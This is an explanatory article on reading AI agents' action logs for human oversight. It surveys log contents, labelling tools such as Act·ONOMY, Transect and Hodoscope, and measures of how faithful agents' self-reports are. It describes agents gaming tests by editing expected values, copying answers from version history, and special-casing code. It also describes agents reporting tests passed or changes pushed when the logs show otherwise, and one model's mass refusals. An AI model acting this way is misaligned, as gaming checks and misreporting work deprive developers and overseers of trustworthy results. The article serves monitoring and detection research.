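# Interpreting long logs of AI agents' actions for human oversight

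## What does an AI agent's log contain, and why is it hard to read?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action until it stops. An action is one tool call, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. Agents now write software, search the web and operate computers on people's behalf, often for long stretches with nobody watching. To find out afterwards what an agent did, people usually consult its log, the ordered record of the messages, actions and results from one run. Researchers also call the log a trace, a trajectory or a transcript. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the last message. Interpreting logs for human oversight means using that record to produce a statement about the agent's behaviour that a person can check and act on.

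Checking only the outcome of an agent's work is enough for some purposes, but the log is needed to see how the agent got there. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of an agent that fixes a bug. The outcome looks the same whether the agent understood the fault or copied the repair from the project's version history.

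### How the loop produces a log

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, described the loop in detail in a case study of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises. Each log there opens with a system message that sets out the agent's role, followed by a user message with the task. The model then replies. A reply has up to three parts: private reasoning, commentary in plain text, and a tool call. The software around the model executes the call and adds the tool's output to the log as a new message. The model then replies again with all the earlier messages in front of it, except the private reasoning, which the software did not pass back. A run ended when the agent submitted the right answer, when the conversation outgrew the amount of text the model could take in at once, or when the agent had used 2.5 million tokens. (A token is a fragment of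 text; in English prose one token comes to about three quarters of a word.)

Even this simple arrangement can mislead a reader. When a model in AISI's study replied without calling a tool, the software inserted a user message urging it to proceed, so a message labelled "user" in such a log may not come from a person. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it can also be hard to establish exactly what instructions the agent saw, because they come partly from the task's author, partly from the software that wraps the model and partly from the company that provides the model. A reviewer who misses one of these sources may think the agent disobeyed when it was following instructions.

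*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records that a coding agent leaves behind. The stated plan is what the agent writes that it will do. The logged actions are its tool calls, each with its target. The self-report is the agent's closing message about what it did and what resulted. All three can appear in the same file, but the agent writes the plan and the self-report, while the surrounding software records the actions as they occur. A reviewer can therefore check the plan and the self-report against a record the agent did not write.

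The separation is not quite that clean, because the agent also writes the contents of its tool calls. In AISI's study, three of the nine models put their reasoning into comments inside the Python scripts they were building. A reviewer who reads these comments is reading the agent's own account, even though they appear among its actions.

### A seven-step example

This invented log is short enough to read in full. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing date test. A test is a short program that compares what the code produces with an expected value. The agent states its plan, "I'll find the date bug in the source, fix it and rerun the test," and then takes seven actions.

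1. Read the test file.
2. Run the test, which fails.
3. Read the source file.
4. Edit the source file.
5. Run the test, which fails.
6. Edit the test's expected value.
7. Run the test, which passes.

The self-report reads: "Fixed the date bug; all tests pass."

Neither the plan nor the self-report mentions step 6. Yet the test still failed after the agent changed the source, and it passed only after the agent changed the value the test expects. The log also doesn't support the claim that "All tests pass", since the agent ran only one test.

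The seven entries do not establish which date the code should produce, so a reviewer cannot tell from them whether the agent cheated. The expected value may have been wrong by a day, in which case steps 4 and 6 together are the correct repair. A developer who read only the closing message would not know that there was anything to decide. Many developers are in that position, since self-reports in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample referred to about one action in eleven.

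### How much there is to read

The UK AI Security Institute had nine models attempt each of 71 tasks ten times, which produced 6,390 logs. Most ran to between 100 and 800 messages, and many contained more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word log takes forty minutes to read. If the logs averaged that length, reading all of them would take 4,260 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

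AISI would have misjudged at least one model if it had looked only at the scores and not read the logs. About 30% of that model's logs were some 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those logs were variants of a refusal to comply, typically sent through the tool meant for submitting answers. Someone who saw only the length of these logs might think the model had struggled with a hard problem. Each such run counts as a failure in a table of pass rates, but AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve tasks it had not attempted.

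In ordinary use, agents work mostly in short stretches, and a person could read the log of nearly any one of them, but there are too many for anyone to read them all. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public corpus of coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their sessions logged. A session can contain several requests from the developer, so it is often more than one run. An earlier release of the corpus, used by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, held 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, an average of about 65 calls per session among sessions that had any. By September 2026 the corpus had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent works for a median of about 20 seconds before the developer's next turn, and only one stretch in a thousand lasts longer than 55 minutes.

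At the other end, a single run can be too long for a reviewer to read. A log of 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, which takes ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger case, in which an agent had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and delegated parts of the work to 79 other agents, called sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens. By the same conversion, reading everything would take about 650 hours, or sixteen working weeks. This estimate is rough, because code and error messages read more slowly than prose and a practised reviewer skips a great deal, but no plausible correction would reduce it to an afternoon. Pilditch and colleagues observe that reviewers' time cannot grow in step with the volume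 of logs and the pace of new models.

Logs are also hard to read, apart from their length, because the significance of one entry often depends on another far away. Step 6 of the date-test log is an innocuous edit unless the reader remembers that the test had just failed after an attempted repair. Those two entries are adjacent in the example, but 400 messages of package installation could separate them, and a sub-agent could make the edit with instructions that mention only "update the test file". *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, accepts that nobody can read every log in a large set and recommends sampling, including reading perhaps five turns on either side of a moment of interest. This is sensible advice, but in the longer version of the example those ten turns would show only a tidy edit.

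### What a log may lack

So far the assumption has been that everything is in the log somewhere. Often it is not.

A log contains only what passed through the software that kept it. If an agent runs a script that alters a remote database, the log contains the command and whatever the script printed, but it may not show the change itself. For this reason, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest that two parties should keep records. The deployer, the organisation that operates the agent, can see how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the company that provides the tool is better placed to see what the agent's use of it did. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, note that these records are held by different organisations that do not share them, and call for a common format for what a log should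 contain. A similar gap can arise within a single run when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent. The sessions in SWE-chat, for example, include a sub-agent's own log only where the coding agent supports it.

The agent's reasoning is frequently absent too. In the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, only 670 sessions (11.5%) contained any reasoning entries, and the median entry was 40 characters long. They take this as a sign that the logs hold summaries of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself, which seems right, as 40 characters is about the length of "Checking the date parser for the error". Sometimes there was little to record. Two of AISI's models barely reasoned although AISI had set their reasoning to "high", and another left its commentary empty in more than three quarters of its messages. When a log contains no reasoning, a reader often cannot tell whether the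 model produced none, its provider withheld it, or the recording software dropped it.

How much a reader loses depends on which layer of the log was saved, and a saved terminal session is missing a good deal even though it looks complete. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked a language model 4,799 factual questions about 37 coding tasks. The model scored 92.7% when given the full recorded context of the run and 73.6% when given everything that had appeared in the terminal window. They kept only questions that the full context could at least partly answer, which favours the full context, but that filter removed just 56 questions, too few to explain the nineteen-point difference.

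Other gaps are deliberate. Chan and colleagues describe the level of detail as a trade-off. A deployer may record everything an agent does, only actions above some threshold of significance, or only high-level summaries and samples. More detailed logs are more useful to an investigator, but they cost more to keep, take more expertise to analyse, and expose more about the people whose work the agent is doing, because a record of an agent with access to someone's files is in effect a record of that person. Some providers therefore sell access to their models with a promise to keep no logs. SWE-chat takes a milder approach, removing credentials and personal details such as names and email addresses, and not collecting the images that developers attached.

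Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less. They describe a bank whose agents take on new clients, where the cost of keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical. They suggest keeping meaningful logs at the right level of detail, with heavier monitoring where the stakes are high. This is a reasonable way to limit costs, but somebody has to decide what is meaningful before anything has gone wrong. If the developer's company had logged only actions that change something, the date-test log would contain just two entries, an edit to the source and an edit to the test. A careful programmer who changed how the code should behave and updated the test to match would leave the same two entries. The log would omit the failed run at step 5, the one entry that gives a reviewer cause to look again, because it changed no file.

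The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. In the European Commission's text, *Article 26* will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Under *Article 14*, those people must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit assessment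 and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. An agent that repairs date tests would probably belong to neither group. It is also unclear what will count as compliance. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many serious failures arise from confusion over who delegated what and whether anyone exercised oversight.

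### The reviewer's four questions

People generally read logs to answer one of four questions, each of which requires a larger inference than the one before it.

A reviewer can say what happened in the date-test log almost by copying from it. The agent read two files, edited both and ran one test three times. The reviewer has to assume that the record is complete and accurate, which can be a big assumption, as the missing sub-agents and remote databases show.

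The reviewer has to decide what kind of behaviour the actions were. Step 6 might be described as "corrected a mistaken test" or "made a failing test pass without fixing the fault", and both descriptions fit all seven entries equally well. To choose between them, the reviewer needs to know what the code is for, and perhaps what the developer would have allowed if the agent had asked.

The actions in this log don't show why the agent made the edit. Suppose the expected value was right all along and the edit was wrong. The agent may have misunderstood how the date should work, or it may have tried to make the test pass without regard for whether the code was correct. The actions would be the same in both cases. The log contains no reasoning between steps 5 and 6. Such reasoning would help, though it would also be the agent's own account.

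A reviewer cannot tell from one run how likely a behaviour is to recur, however closely they read the log. AISI ran each pairing of model and task ten times, which is enough to estimate at least a rough frequency. But the longest and most expensive runs are the hardest for evaluators to repeat, as Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge, and their worked example is a single run. A reviewer with one date-test log knows that this agent can change an expected value after a failed repair, but not whether it does so one time in two or one time in a thousand.

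## How are single actions grouped into kinds of behaviour?

To count how often an agent changes an expected value after a failed repair, a reviewer needs a rule for which actions qualify. No two runs contain quite the same action. The file may have a different name, the value may be a price instead of a date, or the agent may use a different tool. The rule has to ignore these differences but still separate actions that differ in ways that matter.

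Such a rule is an abstraction, which replaces detailed records with fewer, more general ones. Formally, it is a map f from the set of possible actions to a label vocabulary, the set of names for kinds of action. The map is many-to-one, meaning that each action gets one label but many actions can share the same label. If f(a) = f(b), a reader who has only the labels cannot tell a from b. Applying f to every entry turns a log into a sequence of labels, and two quite different logs can produce the same sequence.

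This happens to the date-test log from the previous section if the vocabulary is just READ, WRITE and EXECUTE.

| Step | Action | Operation only | Operation and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the test file | READ | READ test |
| 2 | Run the test, which fails | EXECUTE | EXECUTE test |
| 3 | Read the source file | READ | READ source |
| 4 | Edit the source file | WRITE | WRITE source |
| 5 | Run the test, which fails | EXECUTE | EXECUTE test |
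| 6 | Edit the test's expected value | WRITE | WRITE test |
| 7 | Run the test, which passes | EXECUTE | EXECUTE test |

If the labels record only the operation, steps 4 and 6 look the same. An agent that made one bad repair to the source, saw it fail and then made a good one would leave the same seven labels. Adding the target separates the two cases but increases the number of distinct labels from three to five. EXECUTE test still covers both the failures and the pass, so a reviewer who wants to find edits that follow a failed test would have to add the result as well.

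It is safer to start with labels that are too fine and keep the original entries, because an analyst can easily merge WRITE source and WRITE test later but cannot split WRITE without going back to the log. Coarse labels also cause problems when an analyst combines many logs, since the result can appear to contain sequences that no agent produced.

Process mining is a field that reconstructs how organisations work from the records in their computer systems. Its researchers have long worked on the same problem, which they call event abstraction. When hospital staff admit a patient, for example, their system might record a dozen small events, such as opening a form or assigning a bed. A diagram of the raw events would be unreadable, so the analyst first groups them into activities. Someone who knows the ward can write the grouping rules, or an algorithm can look for events that tend to occur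 together.

Agents' logs are less structured than a hospital's. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) points out that process-mining methods for finding deviations assume structured event logs or a reference model of the process, whereas raw agent actions need summarising before they can be grouped into types. A coding agent may do most of its work through a single tool that runs any command, so the tool's name is the same whether the agent lists a folder or deletes it. Even sorting these actions into READ, WRITE and EXECUTE would then require a person or program to interpret the commands.

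### A fixed vocabulary: Act·ONOMY

One solution is to write a single list of labels for everyone to use. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose such a list, called Act·ONOMY, in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. Its three levels contain ten actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories. The ten actions are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools and the surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. For example, the leaf "recognize knowledge boundary" belongs to the sub-action "evaluating without ground truth", which belongs to the action "evaluating".

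The list comes from research papers about agents rather than from logs. A language model extracted 780 sentences describing agents' behaviour from 35 conference papers published between 2024 and 2026. Gao and colleagues set aside 116 of these sentences for testing and dropped eight papers as off topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. They began with categories from an existing framework for designing language agents. For each sentence, the model suggested a category, and one of six co-authors accepted it, renamed it, proposed another or discarded the sentence. As the team merged and reorganised categories, the number of top-level actions rose from 6 to 13 and then fell to 10. When the model applied the final version to the 116 test sentences, no new top-level action emerged.

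Gao and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of drawing on papers, which tend to describe what an agent is designed to do and may omit behaviour that shows up only in its logs. For example, few researchers would report that their agent edits its own tests.

A language model labels a log by quoting each passage of the agent's reasoning or actions that indicates a behaviour and giving it a label at all three levels. It can consult a library of ambiguous cases that people have already decided. The label counts form a profile of the agent. In 100 logs of SWE-agent, which repairs software faults, 29.5% of the labels were "executing", compared with 17.3% for HyperAgent, which does similar work.

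These profiles are fairly stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew separate sets of 25 logs and compared their profiles using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two profiles are identical. The median distance was between 0.060 and 0.069 for sets from the same agent, and between 0.149 and 0.244 for sets from different agents. It is less clear what the differences between agents mean, because none of the 100 HyperAgent logs comes from a task on that agent's published list of successes. Its profile is therefore based on failed attempts, and comparing it with SWE-agent's can't separate the effect of HyperAgent's design from the effect of failing.

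A shared vocabulary is useful only if different readers apply it in the same way. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two readers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When two people labelled 90 quotes from logs, kappa was 0.81 for the ten actions, 0.44 for the sub-actions and 0.27 for the leaves. They chose the same leaf for only 30% of the quotes.

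Agreement had looked better on sentences from papers. Two of the co-authors first reached 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then spent about an hour and a half discussing unclear definitions, and reached 0.87 and 0.72 on 20 new sentences. That test was small, but the lower sub-action agreement on real logs suggests that they are harder to label than researchers' descriptions of them. Gao and colleagues seem right to conclude that their checks support comparisons at the level of the ten actions, and that finer-grained use needs more validation.

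Language models agreed with each other much more than people did. Three models reached a joint Fleiss' kappa (which handles more than two readers) of 0.65 at the leaf level, but each model's agreement with human labels was only 0.27 to 0.33. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because the samples differ and the joint figure covers only passages that all three models had picked out. Still, the models seem to share a way of interpreting the leaf categories that people do not share. People disagreed with each other just as much as they disagreed with the models, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the models, and there may often be no settled right answer at this level.

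The most interesting pattern that Gao and colleagues report depends on these unreliable leaves. In one SWE-agent log, the agent wrote that it should test its change, noted that it couldn't run a server, and submitted the change anyway. Gao and colleagues looked for this pattern in 32 logs and found it in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each label has a quote attached, so a reviewer can at least check every instance.

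Adding more labels does not always make the distinctions more useful. Act·ONOMY has 120 categories, but one of those for work in digital environments, "modify digital objects", fits both edits in the date-test log. A scheme with only three labels can separate the two edits if it also records each action's target.

### Cutting a log into phases: Transect

Labelling every action produces a list at least as long as the log. Transect, the open-source tool that Pilditch and colleagues released in October 2026, shortens this list by grouping consecutive steps that serve one purpose into phases.

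Transect first numbers the model's outputs in order, counting each as one turn. The turns form a common axis for everything else in the record: tokens used, sub-agents launched, messages from people, and the points at which the software condensed the agent's earlier context. The axis doesn't show how much time passed, so two neighbouring turns may be a second or an hour apart.

The analyst supplies a vocabulary of categories and defines each one. The vocabulary applies to a family of evaluations, such as all those in which agents do machine-learning research. Pilditch and colleagues advise fixing it before analysing any runs meant for comparison. The tool adds a "none of the above" option, because judges who must choose among unsuitable categories can give consistent but wrong answers.

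LLM judges, language models that read a log and answer a question about it, then propose where each phase begins and what to call it. The analyst can run one judge once, run it several times, or use several different models. The most frequent label is used, and ties are broken by the judges' stated confidence. If only one model is used, another model call can review labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a sample of the rest. The finished report places the phases on the axis and links each label to the log entries that support it.

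Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the method on the research run described earlier, which produced almost 13 million tokens. They wrote custom judging steps instead of using the built-in phase labelling. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times with general research activities and five times with task-specific categories, using up to three outputs before and after it as context. Merging neighbouring outputs with the same task-specific label gave 129 phases, which a person can look through in minutes. The phases show a long opening spent on permissions and set-up, then a stretch of building benchmarks and testing, then drafting and self-review.

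In the general vocabulary, only two of the 580 outputs had the label "hypothesising", and none had "analysis design". These counts may understate how much the agent thought about its ideas, because each output could have only one main label. A hypothesis that the agent formed while fixing code would probably count as debugging. Pilditch and colleagues rightly treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

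All five judgements agreed for 81.7% of outputs with the general vocabulary and 82.1% with the task-specific one. This measures how consistently one model labels the same output. Pilditch and colleagues say it doesn't show that the labels are correct, which would require comparing them with labels from people or some other outside standard. They report no such comparison for this case. One would be useful because models in the Act·ONOMY results agreed with each other on distinctions where they did not agree with people. Transect lets the analyst partly check the labels by replacing the category names with neutral codes, keeping the definitions and running the judges again. If many labels change, the judges may have been responding more to a word like "hypothesising" than to its definition.

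Phases make a log easier to follow, but they can hide a single unusual action. A judge might reasonably divide the date-test log into diagnosis (steps 1 to 3) and repair (steps 4 to 7), which would hide the edit to the test within the repair phase. A more careful judge might label step 6 separately as "changing tests", between two stretches of repair. Transect's built-in phase labelling flags short interruptions like this for the reviewing model, presumably because many of them are the judge's mistakes. The reviewing model might confirm the label, or it might relabel the step as repair and so hide the one entry that mattered.

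The labels also depend on what the judges get to read. The built-in phase labelling gives them up to 300 characters each from the agent's message and its reasoning, plus the names of the tools it used. If the agent doesn't mention which file it is editing, steps 4 and 6 would look alike, just as they do under WRITE. Some turns also take their label from the surrounding phase without a judge considering their content, and this probably happens to tool calls with no accompanying text. In the demonstration, the judges saw the full text and the tools' arguments, and anyone using Transect to look for tampering should make sure their judges do too.

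### Categories that emerge from the logs: Hodoscope

With Act·ONOMY and Transect, a judge can use only categories that somebody has already thought of, although Act·ONOMY's software can suggest additions. Hodoscope, which Zhong and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, has no list of categories. It arranges actions by similarity and shows where one group of runs differs from the others. A person then decides what the difference is.

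The method first splits each log into single tool calls. A language model then rewrites each call as two short lines, one describing the action and one giving its likely purpose. The model is prompted to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions, and to make clear when an action failed. Searches for different functions in different projects should therefore produce nearly the same text.

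Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard technique called t-SNE then places the descriptions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. For each group of runs g and each point p on the map, Hodoscope calculates

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − the average of f_h(p) over every other group h,

where f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions around p. A large positive value marks a kind of action that is common in this group and uncommon elsewhere. The reviewer can click on points in that region to read the original calls, or follow a suggested order, which favours regions with high values and avoids showing one near-duplicate after another.

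Zhong and colleagues tried this on three benchmarks, with more than 63,000 actions in total. In one of them, Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of commands that browse the project's version history. The makers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it. With this loophole closed, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost around 12 points. This is the best evidence for the method because nobody had reported the problem before.

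The other two cases tested whether Hodoscope could find known problems. One used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on ordinary ones produced separate clusters for altering tests, adding special cases to the code and keeping hidden state to fool the evaluation. The other used iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, where the agent could again read the answer in the version history. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions involved this, but they formed a visible cluster. In each of the three cases, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and looked at no more than 12 actions.

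They also measured how far down the suggested order a reviewer would have to read to reach the first case that a strict rule identified as clear cheating. The table gives averages over ten trials.

| Benchmark | Full method | Without comparing groups | Without rewriting actions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (iQuest) | 3 | 4 | 31 | 29 |

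The full method beat a random order by a factor of 6 to 23, but the reasons vary. Comparing groups, the central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and even there the result without it varied widely between trials. On SWE-bench, most of the improvement came from the rewriting, and without it the method was no better than chance. A standard clustering algorithm reached the first case at positions 4, 20 and 87, even though the researchers had tuned it with knowledge of the answers. Older and cheaper models for the rewriting and embedding did about as well as the default ones.

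These figures assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right group and will recognise cheating on sight. The second assumption is unsafe. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the commands that read the version history, it labelled the command "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit. A person new to the benchmark could easily make the same mistake. The method's developers also acknowledge two limitations. The comparison shows little if every group cheats equally often, and a single alarming run may not form a visible cluster.

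### Choosing a way to group actions

To find out whether its new agent alters tests more often than the old one, a company needs to apply the same definition of "alters a test" in the same way to both sets of logs. A fixed vocabulary allows this, but Hodoscope's map doesn't, because the positions on it depend on all the actions that went into it. Adding a third agent can move everything, and a cluster has no name or boundary that carries over to next month's map. Hodoscope could show that the two agents differ, but a reviewer would still need to define "alters a test" to say by how much.

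A fixed vocabulary can miss new behaviour in a way that is hard to notice. Unfamiliar actions probably fit an innocent category more often than they end up under "none of the above", where somebody would look at them. For example, copying the answer from a project's version history is a kind of reading or retrieval, so a judge who labels it that way has followed the definitions correctly. The resulting profile would look normal, except perhaps for a little more retrieval than usual.

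Discovered categories also depend on prior choices, because the instructions for rewriting actions determine which differences can appear on the map. Hodoscope leaves out file names, which makes actions from different projects comparable but may also remove the detail that separates step 4 of the date-test log from step 6. On ImpossibleBench, enough detail remained for altered tests to form their own cluster, but this was a favourable case because the researchers had adjusted the instructions using ordinary actions from the same benchmark. The line about purpose is riskier still, because a model has to guess the purpose. Step 6 could fairly be described as "for correcting a wrong expected value" or "for making the test pass", and these descriptions might be placed in different parts of the map.

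A sensible way to combine the two is to explore first, then define whatever turns up and add it to the fixed vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues tried something close to this by giving LLM judges six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench clusters. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen cheating run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. The examples raised AUC from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four judges tested. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the share of cheating runs that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks at the expense of its broader judgement. If so, adding categories based on past problems can make a good judge worse at detecting new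 ones.

Pilditch and colleagues advise testing a vocabulary of categories on logs that weren't used to write it, since categories will naturally fit the examples that inspired them. When a new category is added, older logs need relabelling before anyone can compare them with newer ones. Act·ONOMY lets users add leaf categories to their own copy and submit them for a later shared version, so two teams that have each made additions may be using different vocabularies.

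For the date-test log, much simpler labels would have been enough. The record already contains each action's operation, target and result, and ordinary software can often copy them without using a model. A reviewer could then search thousands of logs for test edits that follow a failed run, and read only the logs that match. The search would miss edits made through general shell commands, unless the software can work out which file a command changes. It would also return legitimate corrections of bad tests, which someone would have to read too.

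## What do summaries of a log leave out, and what do they get wrong?

Developers who hand work to an agent usually read only its closing self-report, not its log or a set of labels made from the log. Before relying on that report, or on a summary written by a second model, they need to know how much of the work it covers and how often its claims are wrong.

### How much of the work a self-report covers

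Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured coverage in the SWE-chat coding sessions, 83% of which came from Claude Code. They treated the last message of each session as its self-report and had a small language model break it into separate claims. Of the 20,641 claims, 63% were about an action, 32% about an outcome such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% about something the agent had not done. They matched each claim to at most one tool call. If the claim named a file or command, they used a text search to find the first tool call containing that name. They used a language model to match most of the other claims.

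Omission is the share of actions that no claim matches. For a log L and a report R,

Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of actions in L matched by a claim in R) / |L|,

where |L| is the number of actions in the log. In the date-test log, the agent's report was "Fixed the date bug; all tests pass." This contains two claims. The first matches the edit to the source at step 4, and the second matches a test run, most sensibly the passing one at step 7. Two of the seven actions have a match, so omission is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71.

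Across 5,115 real sessions, mean omission was 0.906 and the median was 0.949. Reports were about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference too small for a developer to use as a warning sign.

Two features of the method push these figures up. First, each claim can match only one action, so an agent that truthfully wrote "updated all twelve files" would be matched to only one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which gives an omission of at least 0.93 even if all four claims are true. Second, the measure uses only the last message of a session, which may cover only the developer's last request. The agent may have reported on earlier requests in earlier messages. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of five developer messages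 per Claude Code session in a collection that includes much of the same corpus. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe their estimate as conservative because the language model matched claims to actions too generously. Generous matching does lower the estimate, but these two features raise it.

The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report, which they call recoverability. They used six types of action:

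- READ: inspecting files or searching
- WRITE: creating or editing files
- EXECUTE: running commands, tests or builds
- NETWORK: fetching something from a remote source
- ORCHESTRATE: managing task lists and sub-agents
- OTHER

A model saw only the report and listed the actions it implied, by type. It was instructed not to add actions just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. The score is F1 = 2pr / (p + r), where p is the share of listed actions that the log contains and r is the share of the log's actions that the list contains. For the date-test report, the list would be WRITE and EXECUTE. Both are in the log, so p is 1. They are two of the log's seven actions, so r is 2/7 and F1 is 0.44.

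The mean score over 5,289 sessions was 0.202 and the median was 0.143. The scores are low mostly because the reports are short. Even a flawless list of four actions from a 59-action session would score only 0.13. Neither omission nor recoverability shows whether a report left out fifty file reads or a deleted database.

### Reports and abandoned plans

An agent that has departed from its plan might still describe its work as if it had followed the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this by writing the plan P, the log L and the report R as sequences of the six action types. They compared the sequences using LCS, the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of items that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is the share of the plan that the log does not follow:

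Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

Their repair index compares how well the report fits inside the plan with how well it fits inside the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan, and a negative value means that it is closer to the log.

For the date-test log, the plan to find the bug, fix it and rerun the test becomes READ, WRITE, EXECUTE. All three appear in the log in that order, so divergence is 0. The report becomes WRITE, EXECUTE, which fits both the plan and the log perfectly, so repair is also 0. Yet the agent departed from its plan by editing the test instead of fixing the source. The measures miss this because editing the test and editing the source both have the type WRITE.

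In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan and a log, mean divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps. The extracted plans are fairly trustworthy, because a hand check found that 81% of the steps were in the agent's text. In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, median repair was zero and 38.7% of sessions had positive repair, so reports did not generally favour the plan. However, repair rose with divergence. Their Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same sessions and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.548. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans, and closer to the plan when agents departed from it most.

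Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. When divergence is 0, the whole plan is contained in the log, so any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also shared with the log. Repair then cannot be positive. More generally,

Rep ≤ Div × |P| / |R|,

which means that the highest possible repair score rises with divergence, whatever the agent writes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the relationship barely changed when they controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but this does not remove the built-in link. A useful check would be to pair each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and see how much correlation remained. Agents may well drift back towards the plan when they describe their work, but the strength of this tendency is uncertain.

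Divergence did not predict whether a developer would later change the agent's code. This is unsurprising because good programmers also drop planned steps after reading the code.

### Claims that the log does not support

A report can also contain false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often this happens by having an LLM judge decide whether the log supported each claim that their matching rules could not place. They then tested the judge on 99 claims, which they coded by hand without seeing its verdicts.

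| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge found support for 67% of the claims, while hand coding found it for 36%. Agreement was not far above chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.185), and in most disagreements the judge's verdict favoured the agent. The researchers therefore rightly draw no conclusion from their overall rate of unsupported claims (35.3%). They can't use the hand-coded sample to correct that rate either, because they drew it from the judge's different verdict categories rather than at random from all claims. People also found the task difficult. In an earlier round that allowed a "partial" verdict, they gave that verdict to 77% of the claims they coded.

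In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never started a test runner. Its log contained twelve actions, all of them either reads or text searches through the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log ended with commands that only display the state of the local files. A third reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project, but it had only inspected the results of some automated checks and read a few files.

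*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate of how common such claims are. The researchers sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, one per session, and compared each with the work that came before it. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. Their accuracy figures for an automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful.

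This rate is much lower than the 64% of claims that lacked support in the hand-coded sample of 99, and the different standards probably explain part of the gap. Yang, He and colleagues required contrary evidence or a specific point at which the claim went beyond the record, not just the absence of a test, and they set aside claims they couldn't settle. The sessions come from open-source projects, so the rate inside companies could differ.

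### Summaries written by a second model

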